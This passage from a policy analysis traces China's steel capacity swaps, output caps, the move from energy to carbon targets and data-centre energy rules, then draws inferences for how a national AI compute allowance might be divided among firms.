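By late 2019, the government could see that closures had not held back production. China made about 904 million tonnes of steel in the first 11 months of the year, 7 percent more than a year earlier, according to AIST's *China Pledges No New Capacity in 2020* (2020). Zhang reports an estimate that steelmaking capacity, net of closures, grew by 42 million tonnes in 2019 and 15 million in 2020.

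On 24 January 2020 the government stopped provinces from publishing new swap plans or registering new steel projects, and ordered work to stop on projects under construction. SteelOrbis reported in *Capacity replacement plans for three Hebei-based mills halted* (2020) that Hebei then stopped swaps by three mills, including one that planned a blast furnace of 1.33 million tonnes. Officials were to review every swap approved since 2016. In *China halts steel capacity swap projects to tame expansion*, Wood Mackenzie estimated that the review covered more than 270 million tonnes a year of new capacity, and said firms were expanding, often illegally, under the guise of replacement.

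The halt was supposed to end in April 2020, but approvals resumed only on 1 June 2021, under the stricter rules. Plans that provinces had published by the date of the halt could go ahead on the old terms if no one had objected, which greatly delayed the effect of the new ratios. The nine projects that provinces approved in June 2021 would cut steelmaking capacity by only 0.2 million tonnes and ironmaking capacity by 4.6 million, according to S&P Global's *China resumes approvals of iron, steel capacity swaps in June* (2021). S&P expected projects from before the halt to add 24 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity in the second half of 2021 alone.

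### The halt of August 2024

MIIT stopped swaps again from 23 August 2024. Any province that kept publishing plans would be adding capacity illegally, according to SMM's *How did the blast furnace capacity change* (2024). In its notice, MIIT cited poor implementation and weak supervision, and acknowledged that the swap rules no longer suited the industry. Free Malaysia Today's *China puts brake on new steel plants with industry in crisis* reported that steel demand had fallen by more than 10 percent since 2020. It quoted futures analyst He Jianhui, who argued that swaps had led to growth because mills often replaced outdated plants with bigger ones.

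S&P's figures support him. Zhang reports that firms opened 153 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity between January 2021 and August 2024 and closed 133 million. Firms therefore closed 0.87 tonnes for each tonne they opened, although the rules always required at least one. S&P attributes the growth in capacity since 2019 to new plants that were much more productive than the old ones, and to old plants that had stopped working long before their owners swapped them. The timing of closures may also explain part of the gap.

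Market sources put total steelmaking capacity at 1.25 to 1.3 billion tonnes in mid-2024. In 2016, an MIIT official had expected about 1.13 billion tonnes to remain in 2020. The two figures may not cover the same furnaces, and Zhang's sources warned that capacity was hard to estimate because mills could produce far more than they were designed to. Still, comparing the figures suggests that China had far more capacity than officials had planned for.

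China made 1.019 billion tonnes of steel in 2023, so it was using 78 to 82 percent of that capacity, close to MIIT's old goal of 80 percent. Falling demand was the larger worry, with one mill source expecting China to need only 750 to 800 million tonnes a year within five to ten years. Leaving exports aside, mills running at 80 percent could meet that demand with 940 million to 1 billion tonnes of capacity, at least 250 million tonnes less than China had in 2024.

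The halt again left earlier approvals in place. Firms still planned to open 201 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity by the end of 2026 and to close a similar amount. Some of Zhang's sources doubted that the firms would build it all, given the industry's losses.

### Cleaner plants that still burn coal

The case for swaps is that they renewed much of the industry. CREA counts approvals in 2017–2024 for about 400 million tonnes of blast furnace capacity, 318 million tonnes of converter capacity and 128 million tonnes of electric furnace capacity. The approved blast furnaces equal nearly two-fifths of S&P's estimate of China's ironmaking capacity in 2021, though firms have not built all of them. Newer plants generally use less energy and pollute less than the ones they replace. In the sensitive regions, the rules also helped move mills from city centres to suburbs and industrial parks.

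Capacity might have grown even faster without swaps, but no one can measure this because the rule covered the whole country. Firms that wanted to expand at least had to identify furnaces to close, and the public could check the list.

Most of the new plants, like the old ones, depend on coal. Electric furnaces made up only 29 percent of the steelmaking capacity approved in 2017–2024, and their share of output has stayed around 10 percent, against a target of 15 percent for 2025. CREA cites research suggesting that China may need to retire about 350 million tonnes of blast furnace capacity by 2030 to decarbonise the industry. China approved more than that amount of new blast furnace capacity in 2017–2024, and the owners will want to run those furnaces long enough to recover their investment.

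### What changed in May 2026

MIIT published a draft of the current rules on 24 October 2025, according to Mysteel's *China tightens steel capacity swap rules amid industry structural adjustment* (2026). The final version came seven months later, and Caixin's *China Tightens Steel Capacity Swap Rules as Profits Shrink* (2026) described it as an attempt to close loopholes that had let capacity persist or even expand.

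The biggest change is that firms can sell credits to each other only until 18 May 2028. After that, a firm that wants another's capacity will have to take over the company that owns it. A furnace's credit can also go to only one company or group, for at most two projects, so Hexing could no longer use most of a closure's credit itself and pass the remaining 15,000 tonnes to Juxin.

Capacity from a merger gets a lower ratio of 1.25:1, so a firm that uses it for a new plant of 2 million tonnes has to close 2.5 million tonnes instead of 3 million. MIIT warned in its explanation of the rules that a company cannot qualify by splitting its own works into several firms and then recombining them. The draft had offered the lower ratio for capacity that firms acquired from June 2021 onwards, according to SMM's *2021 vs. 2025* (2025). The final version covers only mergers after 23 August 2024, so companies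 that merged between those dates lost the lower ratio.

Large state-owned groups seem likely to gain most. Liu Ru, an analyst at Mysteel, expects groups such as Baowu to absorb private mills over the next year or two. A small private mill can sell its credit before the deadline or seek a merger later, when buyers will know it has no other way to sell. Ending the trade should reduce speculation in credits but also makes it harder for an efficient independent mill to grow.

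A plan now lapses if the firm doesn't obtain its permits and start building within 24 months of announcing it. Plans from before the 2024 halt have until May 2028. Leftover credits from before the halt expire if they still have no project by then.

A steel credit does not come with an energy allowance. If capacity moves to another province, the receiving province has to cut its existing energy and carbon quotas to make room for the new plant. Provinces are not allowed to block capacity from leaving, even if they lose jobs and tax revenue, but a receiving province may hesitate if it is short of energy quota.

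Some firms had used other names for furnaces that could make steel, as in the Ningxia case of 2018. A 2024 action plan banned firms from adding steel capacity in the name of machining, casting or ferro-alloys. The 2026 rules also limit stainless steelmakers' induction furnaces for melting alloys to half the capacity of their main furnaces.

One large exception remains for firms that rebuild a furnace on the same site without changing its type, size or number, which lets them keep all their capacity. Since building a larger or relocated plant normally requires closing 1.5 times as much capacity, many firms may choose to rebuild what they have. That would slow expansion but keep blast furnaces in use.

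Provinces still do most of the checking. They must report to MIIT by the end of each year, and MIIT does spot checks and publishes national totals. CREA notes that local governments have often cared more about investment and jobs than about permanent closures, so the spot checks may matter more than the reports.

Few firms have applied so far. Nearly a month after the rules took effect, CREA found only one published swap plan, for a project in Shandong that had completed its public consultation before the 2024 halt. A likely reason is the weak market, as the OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* forecasts that Chinese demand will continue its long decline. Firms with older approvals also don't need to reapply and can wait until 2028 to start work.

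### Limits on yearly output

Since 2021 the government has limited steel output as well as capacity. The NDRC and MIIT ordered nationwide cuts in 2021, 2022 and other years after domestic steel consumption had peaked, according to a September 2025 analysis by S&P's Chinese ratings agency. An output limit deals with the problem that the invented mill illustrates, because if the mill is allowed to make only 2.0 million tonnes a year, it can't make more by running its new plant harder. A limit also takes effect within the year, while a swap may take five years to remove an old furnace.

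Earlier local restrictions had often applied to particular processes, so mills could work around them. In 2021, market sources told Fastmarkets that northern mills were using richer ore and more scrap to maintain production while complying with limits on blast furnaces and sintering (baking fine ore into lumps). A limit on total steel output covers all the steel a mill makes, whatever the raw materials. But it depends on accurate production figures, and a lot of steel from the induction furnaces had gone unreported.

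The government has been vague about how it divides the cuts. In its 2024 action plan, it continued them and called for gradually developing a system for dividing them based on economic performance, energy use, pollution, quality and safety. This suggests that earlier cuts had no settled formula. In September 2025, MIIT and other ministries issued a steel work plan for 2025–2026, in which they told officials to set yearly tasks that support advanced mills and push out inefficient ones. MIIT will also grade mills as leading, compliant or non-compliant.

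These grades could help a province decide which of its mills should cut most, but they don't settle how much each province should cut. If Beijing spares advanced mills, provinces that have already modernised will give up little, while those with older mills will lose output, jobs and tax revenue. If every province has to cut by the same percentage, even a province with only advanced mills will have to restrict some of them. Neither plan's clause on output control sets a tonnage for any province or mill, so no one can calculate from it how much a given mill may produce.

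The output cuts remain official policy in late 2026 because the work plan runs to the end of the year. S&P's Chinese agency expected them to be gradual and milder than the closures of 2016–2018. The plan also sets a target of about 4 percent annual growth in the industry's value added, which will require more valuable products if tonnage falls. China Policy reports that before the new swap rules, policy discussion had already moved beyond yearly output caps towards tighter control over which firms enter and leave the industry.

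## 2024–2026: carbon targets replace energy targets, and data centres come under the rules

By the end of the 14th Five-Year Plan, planners had excluded so much clean energy from the official energy figures that what remained was mostly fossil fuel. Carbon dual control, which replaces dual control of energy, measures emissions directly and limits both total carbon emissions and carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP). Ministries have also begun applying to data centres some of the energy rules that steelworks have long faced.

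### Why energy became a poor proxy

Emissions from energy depend on three things:

carbon emissions = GDP × energy used per unit of GDP × carbon emitted per unit of energy

Energy-intensity targets limit the energy used per unit of GDP, but not the carbon emitted per unit of energy. When coal supplied most of China's energy and its share changed slowly, a province that saved energy usually cut its emissions by a similar proportion, but wind and solar power weakened that link.

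Suppose the invented steel town gets all of its 1 Mtce from fossil fuels. Five years later it uses 1.1 Mtce, but a fifth of that comes from wind and solar. Its fossil energy use has fallen to 0.88 Mtce, so its emissions are about 12 percent lower, but it would still exceed an energy cap of 1.05 Mtce.

Li and colleagues found that in 2016–2020 Chongqing, Beijing, Hainan, Qinghai and Sichuan, like Guangxi, used more energy but emitted less carbon dioxide from it. The energy targets were also too loose for some provinces. Liaoning, Ningxia, Xinjiang, Hebei and Guangdong met their energy-intensity targets but missed the carbon-intensity targets that China had set alongside them since 2011.

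In 2024 the State Council set out how carbon targets would replace energy targets. Carbon intensity would be the main limit until emissions peaked, which China has promised will happen before 2030. Total emissions would then become the main limit, with intensity secondary. Starting with intensity spares planners from forecasting growth to set a ceiling, a task that had caused trouble with the energy cap. It also delays the stricter limit, on total emissions, until emissions have stopped rising.

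### A 17 percent cut without a ceiling

The 15th plan, for 2026–2030, drops the binding energy-intensity target that every plan since 2006 had included. *Q&A* (Patel, 2026), a Carbon Brief explainer, describes two binding targets that replaced it. Carbon intensity must fall by 17 percent, and non-fossil sources must supply 25 percent of energy by 2030, up from 21.7 percent. The plan sets no ceiling on emissions, but it sets a binding minimum of 5.8 billion tce for energy production capacity. Ten years earlier, the State Council was trying to keep energy use below 5 billion tce.

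If carbon intensity falls by 17 percent over the five years, emissions stay level if GDP grows by about 3.8 percent a year. Emissions can rise by 3.4 percent over the period if GDP grows by 4.5 percent a year (1.246 × 0.83 = 1.034), and by 5.9 percent if it grows by 5 percent a year. Lauri Myllyvirta of CREA similarly estimated, in comments to Patel, that the target leaves room for emissions to rise by 3–6 percent.

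The target also depends on a new way of counting emissions. The government reported that carbon intensity fell by 17.7 percent in 2021–2025, just short of its 18 percent target, while Myllyvirta calculated a fall of only 12 percent. He attributes the difference to an "opportunistic" change of method that added emissions from industrial processes, such as those released when limestone becomes cement. Including these emissions would make the reported fall larger if they declined or grew slowly.

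A rough check supports his figure. Counting all energy use, energy intensity fell by about 4.5 percent over those five years, and the fossil share of energy fell from 84.0 to 78.3 percent. Together, these changes imply that carbon intensity fell by about 11 percent (1 − 0.955 × 0.783 ÷ 0.840). This calculation excludes any shift between coal, oil and gas, but that shift would have to be large to bring the cut to 17.7 percent.

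Process emissions warm the climate as much as any others, so there is a good case for counting them. But the government changed the method after setting the target, as it had done with energy intensity. Under the new method, China has to cut carbon intensity slightly less than it did in the previous five years. According to Patel, it would have needed a 23 percent cut under the old method to keep its international promise to reduce carbon intensity by 65 percent from 2005 to 2030.

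Energy efficiency still matters, even without its own headline target. If the non-fossil share reaches exactly 25 percent, carbon per unit of energy falls by about 4 percent. The rest of the 17 percent has to come from lower energy intensity, a shift from coal to gas, or lower process emissions.

The State Council's carbon-peaking action plan of 9 July 2026 kept an energy target for industry, but a weaker one than before. According to Climate Cooperation China's *China sets out how it intends to peak carbon emissions before 2030* (2026), larger industrial firms must cut energy use per unit of value added by more than 10 percent by 2030. The equivalent target for 2016–2020 was 18 percent. The plan sets no national ceiling on emissions, though it would gradually introduce absolute caps in the national carbon market for industries whose emissions are stable. China may therefore divide a fixed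 amount of carbon emissions among firms before it publishes a national limit.

### Five indicators that every province must meet

Provinces do face a limit on total emissions, however. It comes from the measures for assessing provinces on carbon (*碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法*), which the Party and the State Council published on 23 April 2026. The measures apply to provincial Party committees as well as governments, so a province's Party secretary answers for the results along with its governor. The NDRC runs the assessment with other ministries, under the guidance of the Party's Organization Department, which manages officials' careers.

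The measures have five control indicators. The table compares them with the national targets in the 15th plan and the July action plan.

| Control indicator | Kind of limit | National target |
|---|---|---|
| Total carbon emissions | Yearly quantity | Peak before 2030, no figure |
| Cut in carbon intensity | Ratio | 17% by 2030 |
| Total coal use | Yearly quantity | Peak by 2030, no figure |
| Total oil use | Yearly quantity | Peak by 2030, no figure |
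| Non-fossil share of energy use | Ratio | 25% by 2030 |

There are also nine supporting indicators, according to an NDRC official's explanation published by Xinhua (2026). They cover energy saving, industry, construction, transport, public institutions and carbon trading.

Each indicator is pass or fail. A province is graded "excellent" if it meets all 14, "unqualified" if it misses any control indicator or at least three supporting ones, and "qualified" otherwise. This is much stricter than the treatment of total energy use in 2016–2020, and clearer than the combined grades for 2011–2015.

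The strictness gives provinces a strong reason to ask for easy targets. If a province had an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each of the five control indicators, it would meet all five only 59 percent of the time. In practice the chances are linked, since burning less coal helps with every indicator except oil, but a governor still has to worry about the indicator the province is most likely to miss.

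Li and colleagues projected that 16 of the 30 provinces they studied would miss their carbon-intensity targets for 2025. Only Chongqing, Hebei and Guangdong had lower emissions from energy in 2023 than in 2020. The official method is more lenient than theirs, so the NDRC would probably have failed fewer provinces.

### Who sets a province's targets

Each province drafts its own carbon-peaking plan, with five-year and annual targets for every indicator. Under Article 8 of the April measures, the drafts must follow the national targets. The NDRC and other ministries review each draft, and the Party's Central Committee and the State Council approve it. The approved plan is the standard for grading the province.

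This resembles the way provinces got their energy targets in 2006, except that the reviewers now have a list of factors to consider, including a province's industries, energy sources, natural resources and role in national development plans. The list doesn't give the factors weights, and neither did the 2021 energy scheme. The reviewers must also press provinces to make new energy-intensive, high-emission industrial projects offset their emissions with equal or larger cuts elsewhere.

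China has also not published a total that the provincial emissions limits must add up to. The NDRC may well have an internal figure. If it doesn't, it could relax one province's limit without tightening another's, as it did with Jilin's intensity target in 2010.

By June 2026 all 31 provincial-level governments had published general five-year plans. Liu (2026), in *Q&A*, reviewed the plans and found that every government promised to peak carbon emissions before 2030 and almost every one promised the same for coal and oil. Liu's review does not describe any division of the national carbon target in percentages or tonnes. Those figures belong in the separate carbon-peaking plans, which Climate Cooperation China expected in the months after July.

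The general plans show how provinces might work within the indicators. Seventeen provinces plan to produce more fossil fuel. This need not conflict with a coal limit, because the limit applies to the coal a province uses, and Inner Mongolia and Shanxi can sell theirs elsewhere. No province proposes to cap its use of natural gas, which has no control indicator of its own and counts only through its emissions.

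### What follows a failing grade

The NDRC will assess each year's results in the following year, so it will issue the first grades, for 2026, in 2027. Provinces first assess themselves, and ministries then judge the indicators they are responsible for. The NDRC can send inspectors or hire outside firms to check the data.

A province graded unqualified has 30 working days to send the Central Committee and the State Council a written report with remedies and a deadline for completing them. If it misses that deadline, the Organization Department and the NDRC may summon its leaders. The grades are also an "important reference" for promotions. The NDRC can refer serious dereliction of duty to the Party's discipline inspectors, but the report is the only automatic sanction for a bad result. The measures do not require the NDRC to publish the grades.

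The assessment treats falsified data more severely. If false figures seriously distort the result, the province fails regardless of its real performance, and the officials responsible face punishment. The assessment relies mainly on national statistics and fills gaps with data from the carbon market and other ministries. These sources should be harder to manipulate than the provincial self-reports behind the old energy grades, although firms still supply much of the underlying data.

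Yearly targets could also bring back the rush at the end of the year. A province that is over its coal or emissions limit in November can comply by shutting factories, as Zhejiang did under its energy cap in 2020. As safeguards, the measures require the NDRC and other agencies to monitor emissions and fuel use through the year and warn provinces that fall behind. They also let the NDRC make allowances for natural disasters and other emergencies, though a boom in steel demand would not obviously qualify.

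### Energy limits on data centres

The change from energy to carbon targets matters for most industries because they burn fuel. Data centres mainly use electricity, so their emissions depend on how their suppliers generate it. Local governments control data centres mostly through an energy review, in which officials examine a project's expected energy use before construction can begin.

The NDRC and other ministries tightened these reviews in their 2024 action plan for data centres, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*. Its best-known limit is on power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total power use, including cooling and electrical losses, to the power its computers use. By the end of 2025, new and expanded large data centres had to reach a PUE of 1.25 or less, or 1.2 in the national computing hubs. The limit for new large cloud sites in 2016–2020 had been 1.5.

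A site with a 100-megawatt connection and a PUE of 1.5 can deliver 67 megawatts to its computers. At a PUE of 1.25, it can deliver 80 megawatts, a fifth more. A PUE limit therefore lets a developer run more computers on the same electricity, and it does not stop the developer from building a second site. PUE also doesn't measure what the computers do with their power, so a hall of idle servers can have an excellent PUE.

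Other rules in the 2024 plan come closer to rationing. A city should in principle plan no new clusters or large sites if its existing data centres have been open for more than a year and fewer than half of their racks hold equipment. This requirement deals with idle capacity before new building starts, which the steel rules long failed to do. But "in principle" leaves room for exceptions, and an operator can raise the occupancy rate by filling racks with machines that do little work.

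The plan also encourages local governments to make new data centres offset their energy use by retiring inefficient ones. This works much like a steel capacity swap and has a similar weakness. An old site that draws 10 megawatts at a PUE of 1.8 has 5.6 megawatts for its computers. A replacement that draws the same 10 megawatts at a PUE of 1.2 has 8.3 megawatts, and its newer chips will do more work per megawatt. Computing power therefore rises by at least half with no change in energy use.

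Local governments must speed up energy reviews for AI sites that belong to the government's national layout and fit its industrial and planning requirements. They must also supply these sites with more renewable power and make sure they have enough energy. The plan gives the sites priority, much as major national projects could escape provincial energy limits after 2021, but it does not exempt them from the PUE limits.

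### Steering sites west

Since 2022 the government has also tried to move data centres through its "east data, west computing" programme. The programme aims to send work that doesn't need an instant response, such as storage and offline analysis, to western regions with plenty of wind and solar power. In its 2024 plan, the government aimed to put more than 60 percent of new computing power in the programme's hub regions by the end of 2025, and to have new data centres there get more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources. Some of the hubs are in the east, so meeting the 60 percent target would not guarantee a move west.

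Local governments have added their own measures. Beijing has paid data centres to improve their PUE, and Guangdong has put some under the sea to reduce the need for cooling, according to *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025). Inner Mongolia encourages operators to build next to renewable power plants. Ningxia and Gansu, which are dry, have required data centres to use water more efficiently.

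Chongqing's computing plan of June 2026 shows how far computing work can move. Although the city is itself in western China, it wants companies to help build large AI clusters in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 kilometres away, and use them from Chongqing. Despite local limits on energy, it still aims to have 100,000 petaflops of AI computing power available by 2027. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.)

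### The rules of 2026

On 11 May 2026 MIIT listed computing facilities, along with steel and cement, among the industries whose energy use it would inspect that year. Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that computing facilities will face mandatory limits on energy consumption as well as efficiency standards. In Chinese industry, such limits usually apply to each unit of output, such as a tonne of steel. If MIIT follows that practice, an efficient operator will be able to use as much electricity as it can buy.

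Other decisions in the same month favoured expansion. Two days earlier, a State Council meeting had given computing networks the same status as water and electricity supply. About a week after MIIT's announcement, the NDRC and the National Energy Administration gave computing sites priority for direct connections to renewable power plants.

The July action plan has a separate section on computing. *State Council unveils carbon peak pathway* (Hou, 2026) reports that new facilities should run "primarily" on non-fossil energy and that sites that miss the energy and carbon standards should be refitted. The non-fossil provision applies nationwide but is weaker than the 80 percent already expected of new sites in the hubs. Under the power-system plan for 2026–2030, half of China's electricity should come from non-fossil sources by 2030. If that target is met, a data centre using the average grid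 mix would nearly satisfy the July wording without taking any further action.

### Did the rules hold computing back?

No one knows exactly how much electricity China's data centres use. Ye cites government figures of 77 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) for 2022 and 150–200 TWh for 2025, with 400 TWh expected in 2030. The International Energy Agency estimated only 100 TWh for 2024. An older Chinese report put consumption at 200 TWh in 2020, more than double the later official figure for 2022. Anyone dividing a cap on this electricity would first face the same argument over the baseline that complicated the steel closures.

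Dialogue Earth reported that internet data services used 44 percent more electricity in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while total electricity use rose by 5.2 percent. If data centres' electricity use grew at that rate every year from 150–200 TWh in 2025, it would pass 400 TWh, the level expected for 2030, in 2027 or 2028. One quarter is a weak basis for such a projection, but growth this fast suggests that energy rules are not holding the industry back nationally.

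Efficiency gains are far too small to offset this growth. Average PUE fell from 1.54 to 1.48 in the last year of a three-year programme that began in 2021, which cuts the electricity needed for the same computing by about 4 percent. If every data centre in China went from 1.48 to 1.25 at once, their total electricity use would fall by 16 percent. At 44 percent growth, it would return to its earlier level in less than six months.

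Some of the targets also required little improvement. The 2024 plan called for an average PUE below 1.5 by the end of 2025, but according to Ye's figures the average was already 1.48 before the plan appeared. The plan's limits for new sites were more demanding and probably changed how companies built them.

The rules may still have stopped particular projects. National totals would not show a site that a city rejected because its existing data centres were half empty, or one that a developer never proposed because cooling would have cost too much. Computing might also have grown faster without the rules. These effects would be strongest in the big eastern cities, where companies most want to build and clean power is scarcest. Yet the International Energy Agency found that most data centres were still in the east, where coal supplies about 70 percent of the electricity, so the effort to steer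 them elsewhere has only partly succeeded.

Energy rules seem to have made new computing more efficient and moved some of it without limiting the total, which the government never meant them to do. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set targets for more computing power in 2023–2025 while also calling for better efficiency, and Liu notes that the government is preparing to spend trillions of yuan on AI data centres by 2030.

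Carbon dual control will probably loosen the constraint further for sites with clean power. Under an energy cap that counted every kilowatt-hour, a large data centre used up allowance that a province could have given to a factory. Under the new indicators, a data centre that runs on new wind power adds nothing to the province's emissions and raises the province's non-fossil share, which helps the province meet its targets. One that relies on coal power adds emissions and lowers that share. Provinces with spare wind and sunshine therefore have a new reason to compete for data centres, and 24 of the 31 provincial plans already give priority to connecting industrial users directly to renewable power.

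## What the record implies for dividing a compute allowance

China's energy rules don't limit its total computing power. Several researchers elsewhere have proposed limits on computing power, mostly because they fear that companies will build dangerous AI systems before anyone knows how to control them.

### Proposals for limiting compute

Most of the proposed treaties limit individual training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of a chip's arithmetic). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which name a threshold. These thresholds range from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷, a thousand times as much. Two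 proposals set the higher threshold, including *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023).

A limit on the size of single runs gives a government no total to divide. Companies may carry out any number of runs below the threshold, so one company's runs don't reduce how much another may run. The same is true of the ban on large runs in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which the paper calls a "Compute Pause Button".

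The closest thing to a national allowance is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to figures quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, countries in the agreement would let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. The United States would have a 2032 cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing power relative to Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The plan relies on cap-and-trade, so which firms expanded would depend on permit prices. The reviewer sees no obvious principle for splitting the total between the United States and China.

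The same group's proposals for American law, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, don't divide a national total. One option would require each leading company to split its own computing power in set proportions, for example at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making its models more capable.

Two other proposals borrow from carbon markets. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would cap the computing power developers could use for high-stakes training runs in a given period and require them to obtain tradable permits. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, mainly want to make AI more efficient. They describe two ways to hand out free permits. "Grandfathering"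 gives each company a fraction of its past use, and "benchmarking" multiplies a company's output by an efficiency standard.

None of these arguments rests on China's energy caps or its steel and coal closures. Scher and colleagues draw on arms-control treaties, and Christoph draws on the European carbon market. Bornstein and Bedi mention China's emissions trading, but only as one of several systems that give permits away. The comparison below is therefore inference, and there is no real case to test it against because no country has divided a compute allowance.

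### What to count

The AI Futures Project's minimum shares are ratios, and China's first energy targets show that limiting a ratio doesn't stop the total from growing. Energy intensity fell by about 19 percent in 2006–2010, but energy use rose by about 38 percent. The 70 and 25 percent minimums would leave 5 percent of a company's chips for improving its models. A company with 1 million chips could use 50,000 of them this way, and if it bought another million, it could use 100,000 and still comply. The AI Futures Project would adjust the shares after measuring how fast capabilities were advancing. This should catch the problem, but only after the chips were running. Benchmarking has a similar weakness, because a company that produces more output qualifies for more permits.

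Counting chips avoids this but encourages owners to give up the ones they aren't using. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 AI chips and orders a 10 percent cut, so owners retire 100,000. If 74 percent of those were already idle, the steel association's estimate for the 2016 furnace closures, the number of working chips falls by only 26,000.

The number of working chips could even rise after the cut. Suppose 850,000 chips were working at the start and 150,000 were idle. After the cut, 824,000 are working and 76,000 are still idle. If the owners then switch on the idle chips, the country has 900,000 working chips, 50,000 more than before the cut.

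AI chips are less likely to stand idle than Chinese furnaces were in 2015. Bornstein and Bedi value an H100 at $30,000 and describe an industry that buys as many chips as it can, whereas the steelmakers had far more capacity than they could use. But if a government announced a cut in advance, owners would have a reason to keep worn-out chips on their books so they could retire them when the cut came.

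A limit on use, for example in chip-hours per year, would remove that reason, since an idle chip uses none of the allowance. It could also bring back the rush at the end of the year. A company that runs 10 percent over budget for nine months has to run 30 percent under for the last three. Chinese officials in that position cut power to factories and sometimes homes. Quarterly limits would make each correction smaller.

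The main difficulty with limiting use is measuring it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering among the technologies that treaty proposals depend on but that do not yet exist at the standard governments would need. Christoph is more optimistic, because cloud providers already record use by the chip-hour. Both may be right, because a government could check a cloud provider's records against those of its customers, but a developer that runs its own chips has no customer whose records could contradict it. A government would probably also need a register of chips to judge whether the reported use was plausible.

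Dividing a compute allowance would also require deciding whose share each computation counts against. The definitions on the website of another proposal, Keep the Future Human, count all the computing used to make a model, including the computing used to produce any AI-generated data it learned from. This suits a limit on one dangerous model, but under a national allowance it could count the same computation against two companies. Chinese provinces had a similar dispute over the energy used to make goods for one another, and the NDRC counted it against the province where the factory stood. The simplest equivalent is to count computation against the data centre that performs it.

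### The base year

Dividing an allowance by past use rewards whoever expanded before the base date. Jiangsu's formula for dividing energy among its cities favoured those that already had heavy industry. Coal companies did even better in 2017, when the government began to legalize 400–500 million tonnes of capacity they had built without permission.

AI companies would have a stronger reason to expand early, because they grow much faster. Suppose two developers each have 100,000 chips, and one triples its fleet every year while the other's grows by half. The faster developer has 67 percent of their combined chips after one year and 80 percent after two. If the allowance were grandfathered by fleet size, using the later date would give that developer another 13 percent of the total. If both developers expected a cap, they would order more chips before the date used to set their shares.

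A base date before the announcement would remove that incentive, but it would quickly go out of date. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow by a factor of 2.25 each year. At that rate, the stock of three years ago is less than a tenth of today's. A company founded after the base date would receive nothing. China could use 2015 as the base for its 2016 energy shares because a province's energy use usually changed by only a few percent a year. For computing, an old base date would work only if the planner also kept a large reserve or let allowance holders sell to newcomers.

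Countries would have the same argument. The reviewer of *Plan A* points out that a limit on robots per head would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had. For AI chips, where the United States is ahead, the two governments might well swap positions.

### Equal or unequal shares

The 276-day rule cut low-cost and high-cost coal mines by the same 16 percent. In the later model of the industry, the shortage disappeared when the advanced mines were allowed to return to normal working. An equal cut in computing power would do similar harm, because it would take as much from a developer that uses its chips well as from one that wastes them.

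Planners could fairly compare coal mines by cost per tonne because a tonne from one could replace a tonne from another. No such measure exists for comparing an hour of chip time spent on drug research with an hour spent answering customers or training a larger model. Without one, unequal shares would depend on who argued best. Inner Mongolia won a lower energy target after asking planners to consider its heavy industry, while Guangdong's public letter about its efficiency brought it no apparent benefit.

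Equal rules also protect companies from the government. The AI Futures Project notes that a slowdown based on compute would apply to all the leading companies equally, so officials could not use it to punish one they disliked. That is a better reason for equal shares than the one that prevailed in China, which was mostly to spare officials a dispute.

In January 2025 the Biden administration capped exports of AI chips to most of the world and sorted countries into tiers with unequal shares, but the government later withdrew the rule. Its defenders often said it affected only a handful of countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this defence assumes second-tier countries need less computing power. Malaysia, for example, had been on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. China's division of provinces into five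 groups was also open to challenge, because no published rule explained which provinces belonged in which group.

A reasonable compromise would be to divide users into a few classes, such as leading developers, other companies and public bodies, and treat users within each class equally. The planner would still have to choose how much each class received, but everyone could see that choice.

### A reserve for newcomers and public research

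In 2016 Beijing gave the provinces almost all of the allowed increase in national energy use at once and kept very little for new demands. Jiangsu held back 14 percent of its own share.

A compute allowance would need a reserve for people who have few chips to begin with, because dividing it based on past use would make their disadvantage permanent. According to Bornstein and Bedi, the cost of computing has already marginalized academics and smaller companies, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs in 2023 took jobs in industry.

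The reserve may have to be large to be useful. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI would need at least 120,000 H100s just to answer its users' queries. If a country's allowance were 1,000,000 H100s, a reserve of 14 percent would be 140,000. That reserve could support one challenger on OpenAI's scale, leaving 20,000 chips for all the country's universities and hospitals combined.

Guizhou made room another way, by giving its established large energy users no share of the province's increment. A government whose compute allowance grew each year could likewise freeze the largest holders' allowances and give the growth to everyone else. This would be hard on a successful developer, but it would not require anyone to give up chips.

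Applicants could abuse a reserve by mislabelling their work to qualify for it. After China let nationally important projects escape provincial energy limits, every province had reason to get its favourite projects classed as national. Similarly, a company could run its own work in a university's name. The AI Futures Project expects the same problem with compute set aside for safety research, because auditors would struggle to tell that research from work on better models. It would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results, so that misusing the quota would help their competitors. It would also start with a share of about 5 percent, small enough that misusing all of it would do little harm.

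A publication requirement would suit a reserve for public research, but the group admits that companies might keep their best code out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the research less relevant. The requirement would not suit new companies, which need to keep some of their inventions private.

### Swaps and sales

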